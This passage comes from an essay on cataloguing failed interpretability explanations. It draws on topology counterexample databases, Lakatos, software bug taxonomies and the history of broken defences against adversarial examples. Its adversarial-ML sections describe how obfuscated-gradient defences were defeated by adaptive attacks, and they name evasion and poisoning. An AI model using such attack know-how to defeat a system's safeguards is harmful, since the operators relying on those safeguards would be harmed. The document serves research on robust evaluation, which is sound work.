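The counterexamples described so far come from separate papers, and anyone comparing two of them must first work out each paper's settings. Mathematicians and software engineers faced similar problems decades earlier. Mathematicians collected counterexamples in books and later in databases, while software engineers developed shared numbering systems, classifications and sets of reproducible bugs.

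### Counterexamples in a book

General topology studies *topological spaces*, each of which is a set of points together with a list of the subsets that count as *open*. The open sets around a point serve as its neighbourhoods, so the list describes closeness without using distance. Mathematicians have defined hundreds of properties that a space can have, and much of the subject concerns which properties imply which others.

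A single topological space that has property A but lacks property B shows that A doesn't imply B. In the summer of 1967, Lynn Steen, J. Arthur Seebach and five students at St. Olaf College in Minnesota searched the literature for such spaces. Steen and Seebach's *Counterexamples in Topology* (1970) describes 143 of them and includes a chart of which properties each one has. In a review of the book, Gouvêa (2009) traces its inspiration to an earlier collection, Gelbaum and Olmsted's *Counterexamples in Analysis*.

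These collections help people trying to prove theorems. Scientific American's *Uber, but for Topological Spaces* explains that a counterexample can show whether a theorem needs all its assumptions. It can also expose a bad proof, because an argument that works equally well for a space where the conclusion is false must contain a mistake. Random networks can expose flawed interpretability methods in the same way.

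Experts often know that a counterexample exists without being able to produce it. In *Database-Driven Mathematical Inquiry*, Clontz (2024) recalls a seminar in the early 2010s where the speaker offered a bottle of wine to anyone who could reconstruct a topological space with four given properties but not a fifth. Everyone seemed sure such a space existed, but nobody could describe it, although the answer was a simple space on the real numbers. Searching the web didn't help, because terms like "normal" and "regular" also have everyday meanings.

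### How π-Base works

James Dabbs, then a graduate student at Auburn University, was studying a property that wasn't in Steen and Seebach's book. He built π-Base, an online database that anyone can contribute to, to replace what *Announcing the π-Base* calls "a stultifying literature search". It stores four kinds of entry, each in a small text file:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | $T_0$: for any two points, some open set contains one but not the other |
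| Space | S1: two points, with every subset open |
| Fact about a space | S1 is *discrete*, meaning that every subset is open |
| Theorem | Every discrete space is $T_1$ |

In a $T_1$ space, for any two points, each lies in an open set that excludes the other. Another theorem in the database states that every $T_1$ space is $T_0$. The software combines the two theorems to conclude that S1 is $T_0$. It deduces the rest of S1's properties from the only three facts that, according to Clontz, contributors had entered: S1 is discrete, it has at least two points, and it doesn't have three or more.

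The theorems also protect the database from mistakes, because automatic checks reject any new entry that contradicts one. Volunteers review everything else. The software checks only whether the entries are consistent with one another, not whether a proof is right.

π-Base suggests a first search to new visitors under the heading "A Common Non-Theorem". It asks for a space that is first countable and separable but not second countable:

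- A space is *separable* if some countable set of points has a member in every non-empty open set. (A set is countable if its members can form a list, even an infinite one.)
- It is *first countable* if every point has a countable list of open sets around it, such that any open set around the point contains one from the list.
- It is *second countable* if a single countable list of open sets is enough to build every open set by taking unions.

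Second countability implies the other two properties. The other two together imply second countability in spaces where distance defines the open sets, but not in general. The *Sorgenfrey line* has both but is not second countable. Its points are the real numbers, and its open sets are the unions of half-open intervals $[a,b)$, which include $a$ but not $b$.

Every such interval contains a fraction, and the fractions are countable, so the space is separable. The intervals $[x,x+1/n)$ for $n=1,2,3,\dots$ are a suitable list for the point $x$, so it is first countable. Now take any collection of open sets from which all the others can be built. For each $x$, the collection must include a set $B_x$ with

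$$x\in B_x\subseteq[x,x+1).$$

The smallest member of $B_x$ is $x$, so different points have different sets. There are uncountably many real numbers, so no countable collection is enough.

A search for "discrete but not $T_0$" returns no spaces. Instead, the site uses the two theorems above to generate a proof that none can exist. Other searches return neither a space nor a proof, because the entries don't settle the question. In 2024, the software couldn't deduce for six $T_1$ spaces whether they had a property called semi-Hausdorff, and *Database-Driven Mathematical Inquiry* recommends the problem to graduate students. Mathematicians may already know the answers to some questions the database leaves open, but Clontz (2026), in *Topology, Set Theory, and the π-Base*, reports that several are equivalent to the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove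 nor refute.

### A contradiction that came from a definition

Entering results in a common format can reveal a conflict between papers. A space is *Hausdorff* if any two of its points lie in open sets that don't overlap. Mathematicians have proposed many weaker versions of this property, including KC, weakly Hausdorff and k-Hausdorff. Every KC space is weakly Hausdorff, and a known counterexample shows that the reverse is false.

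While looking for other weak versions to add, Clontz found one published proof that weakly Hausdorff spaces are k-Hausdorff and another that k-Hausdorff spaces are KC. Together they imply that every weakly Hausdorff space is KC, but the counterexample shows that this is false.

Neither proof was wrong. Both papers defined "k-Hausdorff" in the same words, but those words included the term "k-closed", which the papers defined differently. Clontz split the property in two and found that the versions fit on either side of the others:

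$$k_1\text{-Hausdorff}\Rightarrow \text{KC}\Rightarrow\text{weakly Hausdorff}\Rightarrow k_2\text{-Hausdorff}.$$

*Non-Hausdorff $T_1$ Properties* (2023) gives a counterexample for every pair of properties that its chains of implications don't connect. Showing that the last implication doesn't reverse required a new counterexample, which is now space S165 in the database.

Interpretability has many terms that, like "k-closed" in topology, can mean different things in different papers. For example, two papers can both call a circuit faithful while using different ablations, and a reader couldn't tell from the word alone. In topology, the known counterexample made the discrepancy obvious.

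π-Base handles true and false much better than it handles numbers. It needs separate properties for spaces with at least two points, at least three points, countably many points and so on. By 2026 there were thirteen of these, with hand-written theorems to connect them. This is one reason why the 80 or so other mathematical databases that Clontz knew of in 2024 didn't use the same software. It would be a serious limitation for explanations of networks, whose errors are nearly always matters of degree.

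### What to do with a counterexample

A counterexample doesn't determine what should happen to the claim. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians had responded to counterexamples. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) presents these responses as a conversation between a teacher and a class, with the real history in footnotes.

The class is discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that their numbers of corners $V$, edges $E$ and faces $F$ seem to satisfy $V-E+F=2$. The teacher presents a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy devised in 1811. For a hollow rubber cube, cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat leaves $V-E+F=8-12+5=1$. Drawing a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces adds five edges and five faces, so the total is still 1. The teacher then removes the ten resulting triangles one at a time until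 one is left. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total doesn't change. The last triangle has a total of $3-3+1=1$, and adding back the face that was cut out gives 2 for the cube.

One pupil points out that removing a triangle from the middle of the flat network takes away a face and no edges or corners. This refutes a step in the proof, but the formula still holds for the cube. Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample, as opposed to a *global* one, which refutes the conclusion. The pupils soon find global ones as well:

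| Solid | $V$ | $E$ | $F$ | $V-E+F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

The pupil Delta refuses to accept them, calling the hollow cube a "monster" and not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and this solid has two. Another pupil produces two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which have one surface and a total of 3. Delta then declares that exactly two faces must meet at every edge of a polyhedron, and insists that the word always meant this. The pupil with the tetrahedra sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. According to a footnote, the mathematician Richard Baltzer had suggested this in 1860. Lakatos calls Delta's approach *monster-barring*.

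A more honest response is to narrow the claim openly, for example to polyhedra without dents. The formula is true for these, but it is also true for many polyhedra with dents. The narrower claim also doesn't explain why the formula fails for the picture frame.

The third response uses the proof to find the hidden assumption. Neither the hollow cube nor the picture frame can be stretched flat after losing a face, so Cauchy's first step fails for both. The repaired theorem makes that step a condition. Currie, writing on Lakatos, describes the general rule. If a counterexample refutes the conclusion but none of the stated premises, it must refute an unstated premise of the proof, and the theorem needs that premise as a condition. Mathematicians eventually identified polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere as the right scope for Euler's formula. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) agrees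 that such changes are worth celebrating but objects to Lakatos's view that proofs and refutations bring them about.

Defenders of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small could give any of the three responses. They could say that sentences about kisses and necklaces are too odd to count, or limit the claim to other objects. They could also look for the hidden assumption, which is the only response that taught anyone more about the network. Zhang and colleagues did this when they traced how the object affects the model's choice of name.

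The footnotes also show that, without a catalogue, mathematicians missed or rediscovered counterexamples that had already been published. Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube and the picture frame in 1812–13, after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's collection. Johann Hessel rediscovered the hollow cube in 1832. Johann Grunert didn't know about the picture frame in 1827, and neither did Louis Poinsot in 1858. In 1890, Ernest de Jonquières still maintained that Cauchy's proof should have ended all doubt.

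### Fault, error and failure

Software engineers have a different problem. They rarely doubt that their programs contain mistakes, but a visible malfunction can be a long way from its cause. Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate three things that people often lump together as "bugs":

- A **failure** is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service.
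- An **error** is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the cause of the error.

Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The real rule excludes years like 1900, which are divisible by 100 but not by 400. The missing exception is the fault, and it has no effect while people look up 2023 or 2024. When someone looks up 1900, the program records it as a leap year, which is an error. The error leads to a failure if the program displays 29 February 1900, but not if the person only looks at January.

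The same distinctions between failure, error and fault help with circuits. On the sentence where Courtney gives a bone, GPT-2 small answers "Courtney" and the 26-head circuit answers "Sara", which is a failure of the explanation. The error is that the signal reaching the S-inhibition heads lacks the influence of the object. The fault is that the circuit leaves out the components that supply that influence. A list of failing prompts contains only failures, and one fault can produce thousands of them.

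### Diagnosis by counting

If engineers classify enough defects, the totals can reveal problems in how they work. Chillarege, Bhandari, Chaar and colleagues (1992) developed *Orthogonal Defect Classification* at IBM for this purpose. The programmer who fixes a defect assigns it one of eight types, according to what the fix changed. A "function" defect needs a change to the design, an "assignment" defect might need only a different starting value, and a "timing" defect involves parts of a program that run in the wrong order. "Orthogonal" means that the types shouldn't overlap, so that two programmers will choose the same type for the same defect. A separate label, the *trigger*, records the condition that exposed the defect, such as a heavy workload.

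Different types should be common at different stages. Designers and reviewers ought to catch most function defects early, while timing defects tend to appear only when the whole system runs together. Here is an invented example of two projects in their final round of testing:

| Type of defect | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 10 | 45 |
| Interface | 25 | 18 |
| Assignment or checking | 35 | 25 |
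| Timing | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The totals are the same, but project B's testers are still finding missing features. More testing would not help much, because the design is unfinished.

A similar count could help explain why circuits fail. If most failures disappeared when researchers added a missing component, the search methods would be leaving too much out. If most disappeared when researchers changed the metric, they would need to agree more on metrics. But a failure can be counted this way only after somebody has found the fix, and nobody has for most of the circuit failures in the earlier sections. The counts also depend on where people look. Project B might have more recorded function defects because its testers were better at finding them.

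### One vulnerability, two systems

Security researchers record individual vulnerabilities separately from the types of mistake that lead to them. *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (CVE), which the non-profit MITRE launched in 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. Hundreds of organisations can now assign these numbers. *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE), also run by MITRE, classifies the mistakes, from broad categories to specific ones. Taxonomies of attacks on AI systems also classify types of attack rather than individual incidents.

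CVE-2014-0160, better known as Heartbleed, was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. One computer could check that another was still connected by sending it a short message, along with the message's length, and asking for the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 16,000, and receive that byte followed by thousands more from the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

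The CVE record lists the affected versions, 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f, and links to further information. It lets a system administrator, a software vendor and a journalist be sure they are discussing the same problem, even if they disagree about how serious it is.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database links its Heartbleed record to CWE-125, "out-of-bounds read", which covers any program that reads past the end of the memory it should be using. CWE uses Heartbleed as an example of one weakness leading to another, in which a mishandled length (CWE-130) causes the program to read too far (CWE-126, a more specific form of CWE-125). Someone who has never used OpenSSL can use these categories to find similar vulnerabilities and learn how programmers prevent them.

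Keeping the number separate from the classification lets people revise the classification as they learn more without changing the number. "Feature absorption" is like a CWE category, while the "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short" is like a vulnerability with its own CVE number. Interpretability researchers have names for a few such categories but no shared numbers for individual cases.

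### Bugs that anyone can reproduce

A CVE record doesn't have to include everything needed to reproduce the problem. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) is a collection of reproducible bugs for researchers. The first version contained 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs, and later versions have more than 800. For each bug, it provides the program just before and just after the developers' fix, with unrelated changes removed, and at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

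Researchers can check the claim because they have both versions. The failing test shows that there is a problem, and the fix shows which change removes it. Researchers can also compare tools by running them on the same bugs, for example to see which one locates the faulty line most often.

A popular collection can distort the research that relies on it. Durieux, Madeiral, Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, ran 11 automatic repair tools on Defects4J and four other collections of bugs. Most of the tools' developers had used Defects4J for evaluation, and the tools produced patches for a larger share of its bugs than of those in the other collections. Methods for finding circuits could become similarly specialised if everyone tested them on the same hundred failures.

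### Do artificial faults behave like real ones?

Real bugs take work to collect, so testers also create artificial ones. In *mutation testing*, a program makes many copies of a piece of code, each with one small change, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". If any test fails on a changed copy, or *mutant*, the tests have detected the change. If all the tests still pass, they may be incomplete.

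For example, a correct leap-year function might have two tests, one for 2023 and one for 2024. A mutant that omits the exception for century years passes both, but fails if a test for 1900 is added.

This is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real faults. Just, Jalali, Inozemtseva and colleagues checked this on the 357 bugs in Defects4J in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). For 73% of the bugs, the tests that detected the real fault also detected mutants that earlier tests had missed. Another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the remaining 17% had no corresponding mutants. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even among suites that ran the same amount of the code.

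Papadakis, Shin, Yoo and Bae (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found that mutation scores correlated only weakly with real fault detection among test suites of equal size. Size matters because larger suites catch more mutants and more real faults. Suites with very high mutation scores were still better at detecting real faults. Mutants are therefore a reasonable way to find gaps in a set of tests, but a poor way to predict exactly how many real faults it will catch.

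Interpretability researchers could use the same idea to check their own tests. They could take an explanation known to be right, such as one for a network compiled from a written program, deliberately damage it, and see whether a faithfulness test detects the damage. Results from networks that add modulo 53 suggest that some tests would miss a lot, because interventions on those networks gave the results that the coset account predicted even though the networks had no cosets to use. A test that catches every kind of damage researchers think to introduce may still miss the faults that real explanations have, just as 17% of real software faults had no matching mutants.

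### Shrinking a failing case

Bug reports often contain far more than the cause of the problem. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) introduced *delta debugging*, which removes the irrelevant parts automatically. In one experiment, it reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to the single line responsible.

Delta debugging cuts a failing input into pieces and tests what happens without them. Suppose an eight-line file crashes a program, and the crash needs both line 3 and line 7. Neither half of the file crashes the program alone, so the procedure tries removing quarters. The program still crashes without lines 1 and 2, so they are dropped. Removing lines 3 and 4 stops the crash, so they stay for now. Lines 5 and 6 turn out to be unnecessary and are dropped too. The procedure then tries single lines, drops 4 and 8, and ends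 because removing either remaining line would stop the crash. The result isn't always the smallest possible failing input, but no single part of it can be removed without losing the failure.

A prompt is harder to shrink than a web page because deleting words can produce a sentence outside the explanation's scope, so replacing words is safer. If changing "necklace" to "snack" makes a circuit's output match the model's again, but changing "house" to "garden" doesn't, the failure probably depends on the object rather than the place.

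The procedure also works on the differences between two versions of something. In 1999, Zeller used an early form of it to find which of many changes had broken a program. When two analyses of one model disagree, they might differ in their metric, ablation, threshold and prompts. The same search could find a small set of those differences that accounts for the disagreement. This would be quicker than Mahale's approach of trying thousands of combinations, though it would explain only one disagreement at a time.

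### Who pays for the upkeep?

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its contract with the US government would expire the next day. The programme had been running for 25 years and published about 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds it, extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Some board members announced a separate non-profit foundation to make the programme less dependent on one government.

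In September 2025, CISA published *CVE Quality for a Cyber Secure Future*, which argues that the agency should continue to lead the programme and mentions that it is considering other sources of funding. The extension lasted until March 2026, and the programme kept assigning numbers afterwards.

Classifying software vulnerabilities has been harder to sustain than numbering them. The organisation that reports a problem can assign it a number in minutes, but somebody has to study the problem to classify it. In February 2024, the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and CWE categories to CVE records, sharply reduced this work, and thousands of records accumulated without scores or categories.

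Mathematical databases are much smaller and have had similar trouble. Katja Berčič began surveying them in 2018 and wrote to the creators of about twenty. Nearly all who replied were worried about the effort of maintaining a collection and about losing the data when a maintainer retired or moved. Berčič's own index then went several years without active maintenance. It has since become MathBases, which lists more than 130 databases (Berčič, Costa and Roe, *MathBases*, 2026).

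π-Base has lasted partly because it is cheap to run. Its contents are text files that anyone can copy, and its automatic deductions save contributors a great deal of typing. *π-base*, a personal website that is working through proofs of its theorems, counted 858 of them in March 2026. Even so, Clontz admits to having limited the time spent on it before getting tenure, because the work did little for an academic career.

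### What carries over to model internals

Several of these practices need little adaptation. A failed explanation can have a permanent number and a type that can be revised, as a vulnerability does. Researchers can publish it with code that reproduces the failure and, if they have one, a repaired explanation, following the example of Defects4J. They can also shrink the failing prompt before publishing it. The proposed interpretability record would include these practices, none of which requires a theory of how networks work.

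π-Base can fill in missing entries automatically because its implications are theorems. A catalogue for interpretability could do this only in part, because the field has few such theorems, and most of them follow from definitions. For example, strong universality includes everything that weak universality claims, so software could record any counterexample to the weak version as a counterexample to the strong one too. But it could not deduce that a circuit that fails in GPT-2 small will also fail in Pythia.

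Software engineers usually have a specification to compare a program with. The standard for the feature behind Heartbleed required programs to discard any message whose stated length was too large, so OpenSSL's behaviour violated a rule written in advance. Where no formal specification exists, the developers' tests and fixes can serve as one, as they do in Defects4J.

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by comparing it with the network itself, which they can run as often as they like. But they often haven't stated which outputs the explanation should match, or how closely. Without such a statement, the explanation's defenders can do what Delta did and claim after each failure that the explanation was never meant to cover that case.

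Mathematical counterexamples also have the advantage of being final. No later measurement can make the Sorgenfrey line second countable, whereas a circuit's failure on a prompt may disappear when someone changes the ablation. But if the original claim specified the weights, prompts, ablation, metric and tolerance, a different ablation can't make it true. Anyone with the same weights can repeat the calculation and get the same result, apart from small rounding differences. The refutation of that exact claim is almost as permanent as one in topology, although it doesn't establish anything about the next version of the model.

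π-Base also distinguishes between a property that a space lacks and one that nobody has determined. A catalogue of failed explanations would need the same distinction, because the explanations with no recorded failures would include both those that had survived many tests and those that nobody had tested.

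## What did adversarial machine learning gain from recording broken defences?

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Typically, changes too small for a person to notice make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Researchers have proposed many defences since such images were first described for deep networks in 2013. As with an explanation of a circuit, a lack of recorded failures doesn't show whether a defence works. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noted that there were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and that it was often unclear which defences worked.

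### How to measure robustness

A defence's developers have to state how much an attacker may change. For small colour photographs, the usual limit is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8. Let $\Delta$ be the set of allowed changes. The *robust accuracy* of a classifier $f$ is the share of test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for which it gives the right label $y_i$ whatever the attacker does:

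$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

Researchers cannot try every allowed change to an image, so they run attacks, which are automatic searches for a change that fools the classifier. If an attack finds one, the classifier has definitely failed on that image, but if it finds none, a better attack might. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

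Failures found by different attacks can be combined. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on five of ten images, and a second attack fools it on the other five. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but every image has an attack that fools the classifier, so the robust accuracy is 0%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend scoring each image by whichever attack works best on it. Anyone can check a reported failure by measuring the change to the image and running the classifier, without knowing how the attacker found it.

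### Seven defences with the same flaw

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the defences in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences shared a flaw, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

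Most attacks rely on the network's *gradient*, which measures how small changes to the input affect the output. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by rounding the input or adding randomness. The attack then fails to find harmful changes, even though they still exist. Athalye and colleagues called this flaw *obfuscated gradients*.

One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. They reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Athalye and colleagues measured the same 80% with the developers' attack, but 30% with their own. A network trained adversarially without the encoding had a robust accuracy of 47%, so the encoding had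 made the network easier to fool.

In the developers' own tests, images designed to fool a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access had left it at 80%. Extra access can't make an attacker weaker, so something was wrong with the full-access attack. Athalye and colleagues listed this among five warning signs. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a guided search finds none.

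The two defences without the flaw were both forms of adversarial training. The claim for one of them was much more modest, about 16% accuracy at roughly half the usual limit, and the new tests measured 15%.

Athalye and colleagues advised authors to specify what an attacker knows and may change, and to make claims precise enough to test. Their example of such a claim gives an accuracy, a maximum change and the attacker's level of access. They also recommended releasing the code and the trained network, which four of the nine papers had done in full. Finally, they advised authors to try an *adaptive attack*, in which somebody who knows how the defence works builds an attack against the finished version.

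### Thirteen defences that were better tested

Authors largely took the last piece of advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, although almost all had already been tested this way. For most of them, accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model. Every team of developers acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that didn't reply.

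This time no single flaw explained the failures. Tramèr and colleagues identified six themes in their attacks, and the most common applied to seven of the thirteen defences. They needed no new techniques, but they had to adapt each attack to its target. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that broke another defence without considering how to change it for their own.

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier refutations were partly responsible. Those papers usually presented only the final, successful attack, leaving out how the researchers had found it and which attempts had failed. Readers could learn that a defence was broken but not how to look for weaknesses in the next one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore described their whole process for each defence, from their first guesses on reading the paper to the lessons they drew afterwards. A record of a circuit's failure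 could likewise describe the search as well as the failing prompt.

Athalye and colleagues tested every eligible paper from one conference, so seven out of nine is a failure rate for that conference. Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for defences in general, because they chose papers to illustrate different ideas and tested only one of any two defences they expected to fail in the same way. They did report every defence they had chosen, so they weren't selecting the successful attacks afterwards.

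### From separate refutations to a shared test

The website RobustML tried to collect claims of robustness and outsiders' attempts to refute them. It ran no tests of its own, and Croce and colleagues report that people didn't submit evaluations often enough to keep it up to date.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defences in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises its advice as using adaptive attacks, trying several kinds, and checking that each search has converged. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein turned part of this advice into a program, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images on which the earlier ones failed. Users have no settings to tune, so they can't weaken the test by choosing bad ones. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported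 for almost all the models its developers tried.

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched the same year, applies AutoAttack to published models and ranks them on a public leaderboard. It has four tracks with fixed limits. The figures below come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the accuracies are averages over all the models in a track.

| Images | Largest allowed change | Models | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
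|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total distance | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 for each colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 for each colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

To keep the comparison reliable, RobustBench excludes three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being truly robust: models with zero gradients, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation procedure on each input. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard, since a good defence of an excluded kind can't appear on it, but they accepted that risk to avoid badly inflated scores.

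AutoAttack can't be tailored to each new defence, so RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks. Each entry shows the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy found in any evaluation. The software also warns users when AutoAttack's result may be unreliable. Like RobustML, RobustBench uses outside evaluations, but it doesn't depend on them for every entry.

### Failures that nobody engineered

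Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, a dataset of unaltered photographs that an image classifier got wrong, in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They gathered photographs of 200 kinds of object from websites such as Flickr, removed those that a popular network called ResNet-50 classified correctly, and ended up with 7,500. DenseNet-121, a network with a different architecture, got only about 2% of them right, so most of the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong were also hard for another network. A catalogue of circuit failures would need similar overlap between models to be useful beyond a single one.

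ImageNet-A became much easier for models within three years. In 2022, Jiahui Yu and colleagues reported that their CoCa model classified 90.2% of it correctly, which left little room to distinguish the strongest models. A fixed list of ResNet-50's mistakes also can't reveal new kinds of mistake that later models make. AutoAttack avoids this problem by searching for new failures in each model it tests. A catalogue of failed explanations would stay useful for longer if it kept the search procedures along with the cases they found.

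### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench is far from saturated. Its best models still get about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong under attack, and average scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are even lower. But the benchmark shows signs of neglect. In July 2026, the newest CIFAR-10 models Bunzel found there dated from 2024, and a copy of the project's page from February 2026 indicates that nobody had changed the code for 11 months.

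Researchers still rely on the leaderboard and on AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated a new testing tool on the leaderboard's top ten CIFAR-10 models as of March, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as the standard tool in September. Some researchers shorten the test to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, 40 search steps instead of 100, and three of the four attacks. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. A difference of that size could change a model's rank, because the models in places 11 to 14 are all within 0.77 points of each other.

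Bunzel also found that RobustBench gives each defended model's accuracy on unaltered images, but not the accuracy the same design would have without the defence. Without that baseline, nobody can calculate how much the defence reduces accuracy. Bunzel found baselines for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these came from similar designs rather than the same one. For CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the average reduction was 7.6 percentage points. Each developer could have recorded the baseline when training the model, but reconstructing it years later took a separate study and many approximations.

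The clearest benefit of this testing was to show which approach to pursue. Adversarial training survived the 2018 tests and has dominated since, and Bunzel describes all 186 models on the leaderboard as adversarially trained. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47% in the 2018 tests to about 74% for the best models of 2024. Larger networks and more training data contributed, so the rise was not due to the records alone. But without the re-tests, thermometer encoding's reported 80% would look better than any result on the leaderboard today.

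### Two ways to classify attacks

AutoAttack and RobustBench measure whether particular defences work, while two widely used taxonomies classify attacks. One is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is meant to give the field a common language. It groups attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For example, altering a photograph to fool a finished classifier is an *evasion* attack, while tampering with the classifier's training data is *poisoning*.

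The other taxonomy is *ATLAS* (2026), from MITRE, which also runs CVE and CWE. ATLAS has 16 "tactics", each a goal an attacker may have during an operation, such as gathering information or avoiding detection. The "techniques" listed under each tactic are ways of achieving that goal. Separate case studies describe particular attacks.

| | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Organised by | Type of system, stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge | The attacker's goal at each step and the technique used |
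| Maintained by | NIST, with outside co-authors | MITRE, with companies and other contributors |
| How entries change | The authors revise the report in new editions, and readers can send comments by email | Anyone can propose an entry, and MITRE publishes updates monthly |
| How to cite it | The report and its edition | A number for each tactic, technique and case study |

NIST's slower process gives readers a stable text to cite. NIST also makes its corrections public. It replaced the report's file in April 2025, and in June it announced another error that it would fix in a later version.

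ATLAS changes faster and makes it easier to refer to a single case. For example, Trend Micro, a security company, submitted a case study of an attack on AI infrastructure in the cloud, which ATLAS lists as AML.CS0028. A case study records who carried out the attack, its target and date, and whether it was a real incident or an exercise by researchers. It also links to the evidence and sometimes to a CVE number for the vulnerability.

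ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. MITRE can therefore include new techniques early without implying that they are common. A catalogue of interpretability failures could similarly distinguish a failure in a two-node network from one in a large language model.

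Both taxonomies help people describe and anticipate attacks, while a leaderboard entry tests a particular claim. A reader couldn't learn from either taxonomy that thermometer encoding's robust accuracy was 30% rather than 80%.

### How far does the comparison with circuits hold?

Failures are clearer for defences than for circuits because developers of defences usually specify the images, the allowed changes and the accuracy they claim. If a new attack makes only allowed changes and accuracy falls well below the claim, the claim is false. Claims about circuits are often less fully specified, so some of the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found were open to dispute.

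An adversarial attack changes the input and leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas a typical circuit test disables or replaces ("ablates") most of the network. Researchers can take the worst result for each image across all attacks, but they can't simply do the same for each prompt across all ablations, because different ablations test different claims.

Circuits do have one advantage in that the right answer is whatever the full network outputs. To judge an attack on a classifier, people have to agree that the altered photograph still shows the same thing.

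Researchers could therefore state claims about circuits just as precisely. For example, they might claim that when average activations replace all other heads, GPT-2 small's 26-head circuit chooses the same name as the full model on at least 95% of prompts from the original templates. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with that claim but would refute a version that also required 95% agreement on the prompts the model gets wrong.

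Claims about defences, like claims about circuits, can be ambiguous in tolerance and scope. If a defence behaves randomly, a classifier may get the same image right on one run and wrong on the next. For one such defence, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Another of the nine papers proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, and its authors told Athalye and colleagues that the method wasn't intended as a defence.

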